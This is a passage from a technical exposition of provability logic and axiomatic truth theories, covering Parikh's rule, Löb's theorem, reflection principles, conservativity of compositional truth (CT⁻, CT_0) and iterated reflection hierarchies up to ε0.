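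Φ has no proof with a code below J(1000). If it had one, PA could verify that proof by calculation and so refute Φ, and PA would be inconsistent. On the other hand, PA has a short proof that Φ is provable:

1. If some number below J(1000) codes a proof of Φ, then PA proves Φ.
2. If no number below J(1000) does, PA can confirm this by checking them all, and the record of that check is a proof of Φ. Its code is somewhat larger than J(1001) and certainly below J(1010).
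3. In both cases PA proves Φ.

Solovay estimates that this argument, written out in PA, has a code below J(10). Parikh's rule then gives Φ in one more line, but nobody could ever write down a proof of Φ without the rule. Any computable function can replace J if PA proves that it has a value for every input.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* contains a computer-checked lower bound on the size of proofs of a sentence of the same kind. It also contains a computer-checked version of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski's theorem on how new axioms shorten proofs. If no program can decide which sentences follow from T + ¬σ, then for every computable function f, there is a theorem of T whose smallest proof in T is larger than f(n), where n is the size of its smallest proof in T + σ.

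Parikh's rule cannot match that. If PA is Σ1-sound, a program can go through all PA-proofs up to a given size and, for each one that ends in a sentence of the form □_PA φ, search for a proof of φ. Every search succeeds, so a single computable function limits how much one use of the rule can shorten a proof. PA does not prove that this function is total, which is why the limit is consistent with Solovay's example.

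These results show that some proofs can be made enormously shorter, but not that ordinary mathematics would benefit. The sentence Φ is about the length of its own proofs, and nobody would want to prove it except to demonstrate this effect.

### The self-referring rule

Someone who accepts Parikh's rule for T now reasons in a larger system, namely T with the rule. It is tempting to let the rule cover proofs in that system as well. Let R be T together with the rule

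from □_R φ infer φ,

where □_R is the proof predicate of R and so counts proofs that use this same rule. The diagonal lemma makes the definition legitimate, as it did for T*.

R is inconsistent whatever T is. For any sentence φ, R proves each of these lines:

1. □_R □_R φ → □_R φ. An R-proof of □_R φ becomes an R-proof of φ when one adds a last line by the rule, and T proves that this works.
2. □_R φ. This follows from line 1 by Löb's theorem for R, with □_R φ as the sentence in question.
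3. φ, from line 2 by the rule.

Taking ⊥ for φ gives the contradiction. Weakening the implication to a rule therefore does not make self-trust consistent when the rule applies to its own results.

This seems to conflict with what holds for Parikh's rule. If PA is Σ1-sound, then PA is consistent and proves φ whenever it proves □_PA φ, so it is already closed under the rule for its own proof predicate. But PA's definition does not include the rule, and PA does not prove □_PA □_PA φ → □_PA φ for every φ. R's definition does include the rule, which makes line 1 easy to prove, and by Löb's theorem line 1 makes R inconsistent.

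Weaver concludes from Löb's theorem that no consistent extension of a system can let us infer φ in general from the provability of φ in that extension. This is right if the inference is one of the extension's stated rules. It would be too strong as a claim about which inferences preserve theoremhood, since PA would be a counterexample.

The same distinction explains why *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (Nogina, 2014) can safely use the rule from ⊢ □F to ⊢ F in a logic of proofs. The box in this logic stands for provability in PA, not in the logic itself, and every theorem of the logic becomes a theorem of PA when interpreted there.

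### The rule with levels

An index on the proof predicate prevents the collapse. Let T_0 be T, and let □_n now stand for provability in T_n (not, as before, for provability in n characters). T_{n+1} consists of T_n together with the rule

from □_n φ infer φ.

T_1 is T with Parikh's rule, T_2 can also use what it proves about T_1, and so on, but no level has a rule about its own proofs.

If T is Σ1-sound, every T_n has exactly the theorems of T. The proof is by induction on n, and the case n = 0 is trivial. Suppose T_n has the same theorems as T, and is therefore Σ1-sound. In a T_{n+1}-proof, the lines before the first use of the new rule give a T_n-proof of some sentence □_n φ. This sentence is Σ1, so it is true, which means that φ has a proof in T_n. We can replace the use of the rule with that proof, then do the same for each remaining use in turn. The result is a proof in T_n, so by the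 induction hypothesis its conclusion is a theorem of T.

To see what has become of the collapse, repeat its first line with indices. A T_{n+1}-proof of □_n φ becomes a T_{n+1}-proof of φ when one adds a line, so T proves

□_{n+1} □_n φ → □_{n+1} φ.

Löb's theorem would need □_{n+1} in both places on the left. The rule of T_{n+1} does not supply this, because it does not apply to a proof of □_{n+1} φ.

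We can also combine all the levels into one system. Each proof in it uses finitely many rules and therefore belongs to some T_n, so again there are no new theorems. This works only if each use of a rule names a particular level. If the system allowed the step from "φ has a proof at some level" to φ, it would be applying the rule to its own proofs, and the collapse would return.

Indices remove the circularity, but they do not make an unsound theory sound. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) already becomes inconsistent at level 1. A Σ1-sound T cannot carry out the induction above either, because even the step from level 0 to level 1 assumes that T is Σ1-sound, which T does not prove.

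Weaver gives a similar stepwise justification for a rule governing his assertibility predicate, which means "can be conclusively justified". Someone who accepts the system without the rule can go on to accept proofs that use it once, then proofs that use it twice. The theorem prover Milawa also builds up its proof checker in stages.

### Trusting a single concrete proof

The third version of the rule draws its strength from a harmless fact about individual proofs. T proves

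Prf_T(p, φ) → φ

for every particular number p and every sentence φ. Nogina gives the short argument for PA, which works like the one for proofs of bounded length: if p codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem, and if not, T can refute Prf_T(p, φ) by calculation. So a theory can vouch for any proof that someone puts in front of it. Only the general claim □_T φ → φ, in which the proof is merely said to exist, runs into Löb's theorem.

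Nogina also examines principles between these two cases, when T is PA and □ is its proof predicate. Let u:φ mean "u codes a PA-proof of φ". The principle u:φ → φ adds nothing to PA, but □(u:φ) → φ, which infers φ from PA's proving that u codes a proof of φ, is equivalent to Con(PA). It implies Con(PA) because, if PA were inconsistent, PA would prove u:⊥, and the principle with ⊥ for φ would then give ⊥. Conversely, suppose that □(u:φ) holds and φ is false. Then u does not code a proof of φ, by the first principle. PA can check this, so □¬(u:φ) also holds, and PA is inconsistent. Each further box in front of u:φ makes the principle stronger, and with k boxes it is equivalent to ¬□ᵏ⊥. All of these principles together are still weaker than the schema □φ → φ.

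The two-case argument for concrete proofs is elementary enough for T to carry it out for all p at once. T therefore proves

∀p □_T(Prf_T(p, φ) → φ).

Inside the box, p stands for the number's numeral. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, calls this fact small reflection.

Weaver takes φ to be 0 = 1. T proves that, for every number g, T proves that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Either g codes no such proof, which a calculation confirms, or g codes one, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. The second case is valid, though it looks like cheating, and the proof needs it because T cannot rule it out.

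### The quantified rule

Consider now the rule

from ∀n □_T φ(n) infer ∀n φ(n).

Like Parikh's rule, the quantified rule refers only to the original theory T and applies only to theorems. It can look even more like Parikh's rule when written with a free variable. *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth* (Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten, 2017) uses this version in a theory of truth, allowing the step from "A(x) is provable" to A(x) with x left free. This is still the quantified rule, since proving a formula with a free variable amounts to proving it for every value.

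One application to small reflection gives ∀p(Prf_T(p, φ) → φ). If every p that codes a proof of φ guarantees φ, then so does the existence of such a p, and we have

□_T φ → φ.

This works for any φ, so each instance of the reflection schema follows by one application of the rule, and the schema implies Con(T). The quantified rule therefore adds theorems to every consistent T.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studying AI systems that reason about their own proofs, had asked whether a system could be closed under the rule for its own proof predicate. Weaver's example shows that no consistent system of the relevant kind is closed under it. Parikh's rule would not help a machine stuck at ∀n □_T φ(n), because it would first need □_T ∀n φ(n). In Weaver's example this is □_T Con(T). By the second incompleteness theorem, □_T Con(T) is true only if T is inconsistent, so a Σ1-sound T does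 not prove it.

The rule's premise says only that T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. These proofs may all be different and may grow longer without limit, and no finite combination of them is a proof of the conclusion, ∀n φ(n). For example, PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and applying the rule to "for every n, PA proves Con(PA_n)" gives another derivation of Con(PA).

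If T is sound, so is the quantified rule. Suppose that every line so far in a derivation is true and one of them is ∀n □_T φ(n). Then T proves φ(n) for every number n. Since T is sound, each φ(n) is true, and so ∀n φ(n) is true. The rule adds no new Σ1 theorems, because T already proves every true Σ1 sentence. The extended system may prove that a program never halts when T does not, but it proves that a program halts only if T already proves this.

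Σ1-soundness is enough for Parikh's rule but not for the quantified rule. The earlier Σ1-sound but ω-inconsistent theory consists of a fragment of PA and the negation of an induction axiom for some formula φ. This theory proves φ(n) for each n, and it also proves that every φ(n) is provable in it. The quantified rule then gives ∀n φ(n), which the theory refutes.

The variable inside the box causes the damage, not reflection for single sentences. Kogure and Kurahashi cite a theorem of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that a Σ1-sound T remains Σ1-sound after we add □_T φ → φ for all sentences φ. To see why, suppose that T with finitely many of these axioms proved a false Σ1 sentence σ. If T proves φ, the axiom for φ is redundant. If T does not prove φ, the axiom follows from the true sentence ¬□_T φ. So T would prove that one of these true sentences fails or that σ holds. That is equivalent to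 a false Σ1 sentence, which a Σ1-sound T does not prove.

The quantified rule is as strong as the corresponding implication. Small reflection also holds for formulas φ(x) with a variable, so the rule yields ∀x(□_T φ(x) → φ(x)), the uniform reflection schema. Kolmakov notes that this schema is equivalent to the schema ∀x □_T φ(x) → ∀x φ(x), which is the quantified rule written as an implication. Parikh's rule is much weaker than its corresponding implication because it applies only once □_T φ has been proved. The quantified rule also requires a proved premise, but T proves all the premises needed to derive the implication.

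| Rule added to T | Consistent? | Sound? | Conservative over T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh's rule: from □_T φ infer φ | Yes if T is Σ1-sound; no if T proves □_T ⊥, □_T □_T ⊥ or a longer such sentence | Yes if T is sound | For a consistent T extending PA, exactly when T is Σ1-sound |
| Self-referring rule: from □_R φ infer φ, where R includes the rule | Never | Never | Only if T is already inconsistent |
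| Self-referring rule with levels: from □_n φ infer φ at level n+1 | Yes if T is Σ1-sound | Yes if T is sound | Yes if T is Σ1-sound |
| Quantified rule: from ∀n □_T φ(n) infer ∀n φ(n) | Yes if T is sound; Σ1-soundness is not enough | Yes if T is sound | Only if T is already inconsistent |

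## Self-trust through a truth predicate

With a truth predicate, a single sentence can do the work of the infinitely many axioms in the reflection schema. Let Tr(x) mean "x is the code of a true sentence". The global reflection principle for T is then

∀x(□_T(x) → Tr(x)),

or "every theorem of T is true". Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, quotes a passage in which Kreisel and Lévy treat this as the intended principle.

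Global reflection is weak without axioms for Tr, because we can then read Tr(x) as "x is the code of a sentence", which makes the principle trivial. To get from global reflection to □_T φ → φ, we also need Tr⌜φ⌝ → φ. How much a system can vouch for therefore depends on which laws of truth it can consistently include.

### Tarski's theorem and Montague's theorem

The obvious law is Tr⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Its two halves are called capture and release. For any predicate A, capture is φ → A⌜φ⌝ and release is A⌜φ⌝ → φ.

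Tarski showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves both capture (φ → Tr⌜φ⌝) and release (Tr⌜φ⌝ → φ) for every sentence φ of its own language. The diagonal lemma supplies a liar sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬Tr⌜λ⌝. Capture and release for λ give λ ↔ Tr⌜λ⌝, so Tr⌜λ⌝ is equivalent to its own negation. It follows that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. If one did, all the equivalences φ ↔ Tr⌜φ⌝ would be true, so they could not contradict the other truths of arithmetic.

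In 1963 Richard Montague proved a stronger result, in which a rule replaces capture. A theory is inconsistent if it has release for every sentence and the rule "from φ infer A⌜φ⌝", which applies only to theorems. The argument is the one that made T* inconsistent, with the rule in place of D1. Let λ be the liar sentence for A, equivalent to ¬A⌜λ⌝. Release gives ¬A⌜λ⌝ and hence λ, and the rule then gives A⌜λ⌝. Montague was writing about necessity, but the proof works whatever A means, including truth, knowledge or provability by some ideal reasoner.

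In classical logic, the reverse combination is also inconsistent. Suppose a theory has capture for every sentence and the rule "from A⌜φ⌝ infer φ". By capture, λ implies A⌜λ⌝, and by the diagonal lemma, λ implies ¬A⌜λ⌝, so the theory proves ¬λ. Since ¬λ is equivalent to A⌜λ⌝, the rule then gives λ, which contradicts ¬λ.

### The Friedman–Sheard theory

If one implication and one rule are too much, we can try two rules. The Friedman–Sheard theory, or FS, after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard (1987), extends PA with a predicate Tr and allows induction for all formulas, including those that contain Tr. Its axioms describe how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts:

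- an equation between two terms is true if and only if the terms have the same value;
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true;
- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true, and similarly for the other connectives;
- ∀x φ(x) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every number n, and similarly for ∃.

These clauses cover all sentences, including those that contain Tr. FS also has the rules "from φ infer Tr⌜φ⌝" and "from Tr⌜φ⌝ infer φ".

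FS is consistent, but Vann McGee showed in 1985 that theories of this kind are ω-inconsistent. For any sentence μ, let μ_0 be μ itself and let μ_{n+1} be the sentence "μ_n is true". The diagonal lemma supplies a μ such that FS proves

μ ↔ "for some n, μ_n is not true".

FS proves μ by contradiction:

1. Suppose ¬μ. Then every μ_n is true, and in particular μ is true.
2. Every μ_{n+1} is true as well. In other words, for each n the sentence "μ_n is true" is true. By the clause for ∀, the sentence "for every n, μ_n is true" is true.
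3. FS proves that this last sentence is equivalent to ¬μ. By the first rule the equivalence is true, so ¬μ is true.
4. By the clause for negation, μ is not true, which contradicts line 1.

So FS proves that some μ_n is not true. But FS also proves "μ_0 is true", "μ_1 is true", and so on for each n, by applying the first rule repeatedly, starting from μ.

Despite this, Volker Halbach proved in 1994 that every purely arithmetical theorem of FS is true. We can see why by revising the meaning of Tr in stages. Let X_0 be any set of sentences. At stage k, the numbers are the ordinary natural numbers and Tr applies to the sentences in X_k. Let X_{k+1} contain exactly the sentences that hold at stage k.

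From stage 1 on, all the axioms of FS hold, because the sentences that hold in a given structure obey the clauses above. If φ holds at every stage from m on, Tr⌜φ⌝ holds at every stage from m + 1 on. Conversely, if Tr⌜φ⌝ holds from stage m on, where m is at least 1, φ holds from stage m − 1 on. A proof in FS uses the two rules finitely often, so every theorem holds at all sufficiently late stages. An arithmetical sentence does not contain Tr and has the same truth value at every stage, so if FS proves it, it is true. (The liar sentence changes its value from each stage to the next, so FS neither proves nor refutes it.)

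The theorems of FS do not all hold at any one stage. Suppose X_0 contains every sentence. Then at each stage k from 1 on, μ_{k−1} is the only untrue member of the series μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, .... "Some μ_n is not true" therefore holds at every stage from 1 on, while each statement "μ_n is true" holds from some stage on. Because FS is ω-inconsistent, no fixed meaning of Tr over the ordinary numbers makes all its theorems true, but its theorems about numbers can still be true.

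Anyone who trusts FS still cannot consistently express that trust with FS's own truth predicate. Halbach reaches nearly the same theory by repeated reflection. He starts with PA, full induction and the clauses for connectives and quantifiers, which together are conservative over PA. He then adds global reflection for this theory, then for the resulting theory, and so on through all finite steps. The union is FS without its second rule, and its arithmetical theorems are true. Adding global reflection for the union makes it inconsistent. The union proves μ_n for each n, and PA proves that it does, so global reflection gives "for every n, μ_n is true", which is ¬μ. The quantified rule of the previous section would have the same effect.

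Theories based on Saul Kripke's construction of truth have a related problem. Kripke builds sets of sentences that contain φ exactly when they contain Tr⌜φ⌝, and the consistent ones contain neither the liar sentence λ nor ¬λ. A classical theory of these sets proves λ ∨ ¬λ, which no consistent one contains. Fischer and colleagues show that adding global reflection would therefore exclude all the consistent sets, because it would imply that λ ∨ ¬λ is true. They weaken the logic instead. Their system allows inference from φ to Tr⌜φ⌝ and back for every sentence, even under further assumptions, but does not prove λ ∨ ¬λ. The rule versions of global and uniform reflection then coincide. Purely arithmetical reasoning remains classical, but φ ∨ ¬φ is no longer a general law in reasoning about truth.

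### Truth for arithmetical sentences only

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by applying the truth predicate Tr only to sentences that do not contain it. The liar sentence contains Tr, so the axioms no longer cover it. We can then ask whether adding Tr yields new arithmetical theorems.

The weakest theory of this kind adds to PA just the equivalences Tr⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for arithmetical φ. It is conservative over PA by a translation that Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, trace back to Tarski. Any one proof uses the equivalences for finitely many sentences φ_1, …, φ_k. Replace Tr(x) throughout the proof by

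(x = ⌜φ_1⌝ ∧ φ_1) ∨ … ∨ (x = ⌜φ_k⌝ ∧ φ_k).

The replacement makes every equivalence in the proof provable in PA. It also turns induction for formulas containing Tr into ordinary induction, so the argument still works when full induction for these formulas is added. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019) state this in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* for the version of the equivalences with free number variables.

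But these equivalences do not prove general laws, such as "a conjunction is true if and only if both its parts are". The theory CT⁻ (compositional truth) adds such laws to PA as axioms. They are the clauses listed for FS, restricted to arithmetical sentences. CT⁻ has induction only for arithmetical formulas, while CT extends induction to all formulas, including those containing Tr.

CT proves global reflection for PA by induction on the lines of a proof. The axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, CT proves Con(PA). This argument does not extend to CT itself, because theorems of CT may contain Tr, and stating that all of them are true takes a second truth predicate. CT⁻, by contrast, is conservative over PA, as Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan essentially proved in 1981.

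The translation above does not work for CT⁻, so conservativity needs a different proof. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, but the clauses of CT⁻ apply to all arithmetical sentences at once.

Ali Enayat and Albert Visser found a flexible method for building models with a truth predicate, which *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło 2021) sets out in full. Suppose PA does not prove φ, and take a model M of PA in which φ is false. M may contain nonstandard sentences, which are elements that count in M as codes of sentences although no one could write those sentences down. One example is 0 = 1 ∨ 0 = 1 ∨ … ∨ 0 = 1 with a nonstandard number of disjuncts. The truth predicate Tr has to apply or fail to apply to these as well.

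Any finite set of the clauses is easy to satisfy because it involves only finitely many formulas of M. We can give arbitrary truth values to the formulas for which no clause has to hold, then work upwards, computing the value of each remaining formula from its parts. (Strictly, the values also depend on the numbers the variables stand for.) By the compactness theorem, which says that a set of sentences has a model if each finite subset has one, some larger model M_1 has a predicate that obeys the clauses for all formulas of M. We can choose M_1 so that the same arithmetical statements about elements of M hold in both models.

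M_1 may contain new formulas that the truth predicate does not yet cover. Repeating the step, while keeping the truth values already fixed, gives M_2, M_3 and so on. The union of these models satisfies CT⁻. Since φ is still false in the union, CT⁻ does not prove φ.

The proof assumes the compactness theorem and relies on being free to enlarge M. Some models have to be enlarged. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (Leigh 2013) cites the known result that a countable nonstandard model of PA has a suitable truth predicate if and only if it is recursively saturated. Roughly, this means that if every finite part of a computable list of conditions is satisfied by some element of the model, then a single element satisfies the whole list. Not every model is recursively saturated, but every model can be enlarged to one that is, and the 1981 proof relied on this.

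**Eliminating cuts.** Leigh instead transforms proofs to eliminate cuts. A cut is the use of a lemma, as when one proves Tr(t), derives the conclusion from it, and then drops it. In a suitable calculus, a proof with a truth-free conclusion and no cuts on formulas containing Tr does not contain Tr, so it is a proof in the base theory. The usual procedure replaces a cut on the truth of a complex sentence with cuts on the truth of its parts, and it ends because the sentences become simpler.

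The difficulty is that t may be a variable, in which case the lemma is about the truth of an unspecified sentence, whose complexity has no fixed limit from which to count down. Leigh finds that an earlier proof by Halbach overlooked this. Halbach's method removes a cut only if the base theory proves that the complexity of the sentence is below some particular number. Leigh's bounding lemma repairs the proof by showing that any proof of a truth-free conclusion can be rewritten so that every cut on truth meets this condition. Each round of elimination then lowers the maximum complexity by one, while the number of truth rules along any branch may grow from a to 3^a.

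This argument uses no models and produces an actual proof in the old theory, though that proof may be enormously longer. It assumes that the base theory has axioms that are simple to recognise and contains a weak arithmetic with exponentiation and induction for bounded formulas, in which every quantifier has an upper limit. The result therefore also covers theories much weaker than PA. Wcisło and Łełyk (2017), in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate*, credit Leigh with the first complete proof for truth. Kotlarski and his co-authors had treated satisfaction of formulas, and Enayat and Visser had treated languages without function symbols.

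### Where conservativity is lost

CT proves global reflection by showing that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules preserve truth, then using induction to conclude that the last line of every proof is true. Leigh proves that adding "every axiom of PA is true" to CT⁻ is conservative, and CT⁻ already proves that modus ponens preserves truth. For a proof with twelve lines, one could then show that each line is true, one at a time. But global reflection covers proofs of every length, so the argument needs induction for a statement that contains Tr.

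The natural version of the argument uses induction for formulas with one unlimited "for all". Whether induction for bounded formulas is enough was long unclear. CT_0 is CT⁻ with induction for bounded formulas that may contain Tr. Kotlarski published a proof that CT_0 implies global reflection, but Visser and Richard Heck independently found a gap in it. Wcisło and Łełyk finally proved that CT_0 is not conservative:

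1. By induction on the number of disjuncts, CT_0 proves disjunctive correctness: a disjunction of any finite length is true if and only if one of its disjuncts is.
2. CT_0 also proves internal induction, which is induction for every property of the form "φ(x) is true", where φ is a single arithmetical formula.
3. For each c there is an arithmetical formula T_c(x) that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to c. It is a long disjunction with one part for each level of complexity. Let T′_c(x) mean "the sentence T_c(x) is true".
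4. By disjunctive correctness, T′_c obeys the clauses for truth up to complexity c. By internal induction, it satisfies induction for all formulas. Both hold even if c is nonstandard.
5. For any PA-proof, one can choose c large enough for all its lines and show by induction that each line satisfies T′_c. Combining the predicates T′_c for all c gives a new truth predicate, which satisfies global reflection.

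CT_0 therefore proves every arithmetical consequence of global reflection, including Con(PA). Łełyk later showed that CT_0 and CT⁻ with global reflection are the same theory.

CT⁻ remains conservative when internal induction is added, so internal induction alone does not explain the strength of CT_0. Enayat and Pakhomov (2018), in *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction*, traced that strength to disjunctive correctness, which is enough to turn CT⁻ into CT_0. Cieśliński and colleagues then split disjunctive correctness into two principles. Adding the principle that a true disjunction has a true disjunct gives all of CT_0, while adding the converse, that a disjunction with a true disjunct is true, is conservative.

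Their argument shows how a law about disjunctions can replace induction. Suppose that φ_0 is true and that whenever φ_i is true, so is φ_{i+1}, up to some last φ_c. Let ψ_0 be φ_0, and let ψ_{j+1} be the sentence

¬φ_{j+1} → (¬ψ_0 ∨ ¬ψ_1 ∨ … ∨ ¬ψ_j),

with the disjuncts grouped from the left, so that each longer disjunction is the previous one with a single disjunct added.

Every ψ_j is true. Suppose some ψ_j is not. Then j > 0, φ_j is not true, and the disjunction in ψ_j is not true. Its last disjunct, ¬ψ_{j−1}, is therefore not true, so ψ_{j−1} is true. The disjunction without that last disjunct is also not true, and it is the disjunction in ψ_{j−1}, so ψ_{j−1} can be true only if φ_{j−1} is. (If j = 1, ψ_0 is φ_0.) Then φ_j is true, a contradiction. This step refers only to the previous index and uses no induction.

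Now suppose some φ_j is not true. Since ψ_j is true, its disjunction ¬ψ_0 ∨ … ∨ ¬ψ_{j−1} must be true. By the principle, some disjunct ¬ψ_i is true. This contradicts the fact that every ψ_i is true, so every φ_j is true. This is induction along a sequence of sentences, which the soundness proof lacked.

Conservativity is thus lost when we add to CT⁻ the principle that every true disjunction, whatever its length, has a true disjunct. CT⁻ proves this principle for each fixed number of disjuncts, but not for all lengths at once. Cieśliński and colleagues build models of CT⁻ in which every disjunction with a nonstandard number of disjuncts is true, including 0 = 1 ∨ 0 = 1 ∨ … ∨ 0 = 1. If we remove disjuncts from this one at a time, the result stays true as long as the number left is nonstandard. There is therefore no shortest true disjunction of this kind, and CT⁻ cannot rule this out because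 it lacks induction for Tr.

| Theory added to PA | Conservative over PA? |
|---|---|
| Tr⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ for arithmetical φ, with full induction for Tr | Yes |
| CT⁻, alone or with internal induction | Yes |
| CT⁻ + "every axiom of PA is true" | Yes |
| CT⁻ + "a disjunction with a true disjunct is true" | Yes |
| CT⁻ + "every propositional tautology is true" | Cieśliński and colleagues leave this open |
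| CT⁻ + "a true disjunction has a true disjunct" | No |
| CT⁻ + "whatever follows from truths by propositional logic is true" | No |
| CT⁻ + bounded induction for Tr, or + global reflection | No |

The four principles in the last three rows all give the same theory, CT_0. However, whether a principle is conservative can depend on details of its formulation. If one groups long disjunctions as a balanced tree instead of from the left, "a true disjunction has a true disjunct" becomes conservative, though it is never conservative when combined with its converse. Cieśliński and colleagues also assume that the truth of a sentence depends only on the values of its terms, so that "2 + 2 is even" is true exactly when "4 is even" is. They do not know whether CT_0 is conservative if one drops this assumption and uses a common alternative wording of the quantifier clauses.

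A theory of truth can also have both full induction and compositional clauses and remain conservative, if the clauses do not apply to every formula. *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020) describes a truth predicate with full induction whose clauses hold for formulas up to an unspecified nonstandard depth. The clauses therefore cover every formula that anyone could write down, but a nonstandard proof may contain deeper formulas.

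According to *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025), CT_0 proves exactly the arithmetical sentences provable by adding reflection to PA, then adding reflection for the resulting theory, and so on through all finite steps. Enayat's *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) shows that closure of truth under propositional proofs also implies both disjunctive correctness and internal induction over Kripke–Platek set theory, a weak set theory, so the implication does not depend on starting from PA.

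### Should a theory of truth be conservative?

Deflationists about truth hold that "true" has no content and is only a logical device, useful for endorsing many statements at once. Wcisło and Łełyk describe how critics, notably Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland, made this claim precise. If truth has no content, adding its laws to PA should not yield new theorems about numbers. But an adequate theory of truth should prove that the theorems of PA are true, and any theory that proves this also proves Con(PA). The critics conclude that truth is not merely a logical device.

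Hartry Field replied in 1999 that the new theorems come from induction for formulas containing "true", not from truth itself. He argued that we accept this induction because of what the natural numbers are like, since it would hold equally for any other meaningful predicate. The conservativity of CT⁻ supports him, since CT⁻ has the compositional laws of truth but not that induction.

The results on disjunctions challenge Field's reply. The principle that a true disjunction has a true disjunct does not mention induction, and it looks as much like a law of truth as the clause for two disjuncts, yet it is not conservative. Field's defenders can answer that we believe it for long disjunctions only because each has finitely many disjuncts, which is again a fact about numbers. I find no flaw in that answer, but it implies that the laws that belong to truth alone are too weak to show that a long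 true disjunction has a true disjunct.

Neil Tennant offered a different defence in 2002, arguing that a deflationist who accepts PA can express confidence in it without a truth predicate, by adopting the reflection schema. But the schema also proves Con(PA), so the new theorems remain and need some other justification. Halbach doubts that accepting PA is enough to justify them. He suspects that people informally add a theory of truth, use it to construct a proof of soundness, and then forget that they added it.

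## Rising hierarchies in which each theory vouches for the ones below

No consistent theory can include a reflection principle for all its own proofs, but a theory can include one for the proofs of a weaker theory. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy. Let T_0 be T, and let T_{n+1} be T_n together with uniform reflection for T_n, which has the axiom

∀x(□_n φ(x) → φ(x))

for every arithmetical formula φ(x). Here □_n stands for provability in this new T_n, not in the earlier theory with n levels of the reflection rule. That rule added no theorems to a Σ1-sound T. Each step of the new hierarchy does add some, since T_{n+1} proves Con(T_n), which a consistent T_n does not prove. The union of T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on is T_ω. One can then add reflection for T_ω and continue, taking unions again at every later stage that has no immediate predecessor.

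### Where Löb's argument stops

The axioms of T_1 include □_0 φ → φ for every sentence φ. We can look for a contradiction by substituting ⊥ for φ in the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem. The sentence L in that proof can be about either T_1-proofs or T_0-proofs.

Suppose first that L is equivalent to □_1 L → ⊥. The first seven lines hold and give □_1 L → □_1 ⊥. Line 8 would have to be □_1 ⊥ → ⊥, but T_1 only has the axiom □_0 ⊥ → ⊥, so the argument stops there.

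Now let L be equivalent to □_0 L → ⊥. Line 7 becomes □_0 L → □_0 ⊥, the axiom applies, and T_1 proves L at line 10. D1 then gives □_1 L. But the contradiction at line 12 needs □_0 L, and the proof of L used an axiom that T_0 lacks. T_1 has proved that L has no proof in T_0, which is true if T_0 is consistent.

### Soundness at every level

The failure of one argument does not show that T_1 is consistent. However, if T_0 is sound, then every level is sound, by induction. Suppose T_n is sound, and take any formula φ(x) and any number k. If T_n proves φ(k), then φ(k) is true. So every new axiom of T_{n+1} is true, and T_{n+1} is sound. Any proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some T_n. T_ω is therefore sound too.

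Consistency is not enough for T_0, and neither is Σ1-soundness. Uniform reflection yields everything the quantified rule does, and that rule already made a Σ1-sound theory inconsistent.

No level proves that the whole hierarchy is consistent, either. T_ω proves Con(T_n) for each particular n, but if T_ω is consistent, it does not prove "for every n, Con(T_n)", because that statement would imply Con(T_ω).

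### What one step costs

Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy measured the strength of uniform reflection in 1968. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues, 2015) cites their result that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), together with uniform reflection for PRA, proves exactly the theorems of PA. PRA is a weak theory that many logicians take to capture David Hilbert's "finitist" mathematics, which avoids completed infinities.

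Reflection produces induction. PRA can derive φ(n) from φ(0) and ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) in n steps for any particular n, and it proves that such a derivation exists for every n. Uniform reflection turns this into the induction axiom for φ.

Reflection for PA yields a longer form of induction, which uses ordinals. Ordinals number the positions in a well-ordering, an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a least member. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, …, ω·2, …, ω², …, ω^ω and so on. The ordinal ε0 is the first after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …. Every ordinal between 0 and ε0 is a finite sum of powers of ω with smaller ordinals as exponents. It therefore has a finite notation, which can be coded as a number, and a program can tell which of two notations stands for the smaller ordinal.

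Transfinite induction up to α is the principle that, for every formula φ, if φ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then φ holds of every ordinal below α. Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves this for each particular α below ε0, but not for ε0 itself. Freund (2016) notes in *Slow Reflection* that PA can also prove the positive half of Gentzen's result, namely that for every α below ε0, PA proves induction up to α. Uniform reflection removes "PA proves" from that statement, and the result amounts to induction up to ε0.

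Conversely, PA with induction up to ε0 proves uniform reflection for PA. Given a PA-proof of φ, replace its uses of induction with a rule that infers ∀x ψ(x) from the infinitely many premises ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), …. This gives an infinite tree whose height is an ordinal below ε0. Then eliminate the cuts in rounds, as in the previous section. Each round raises the height from α to about ω^α, and finitely many rounds are enough, so the height stays below ε0. Every formula in the final tree is at most as complex as φ, and PA can define truth for such formulas. Transfinite induction on the height shows that they are all true, including φ. (PA works with finite codes for these trees.)

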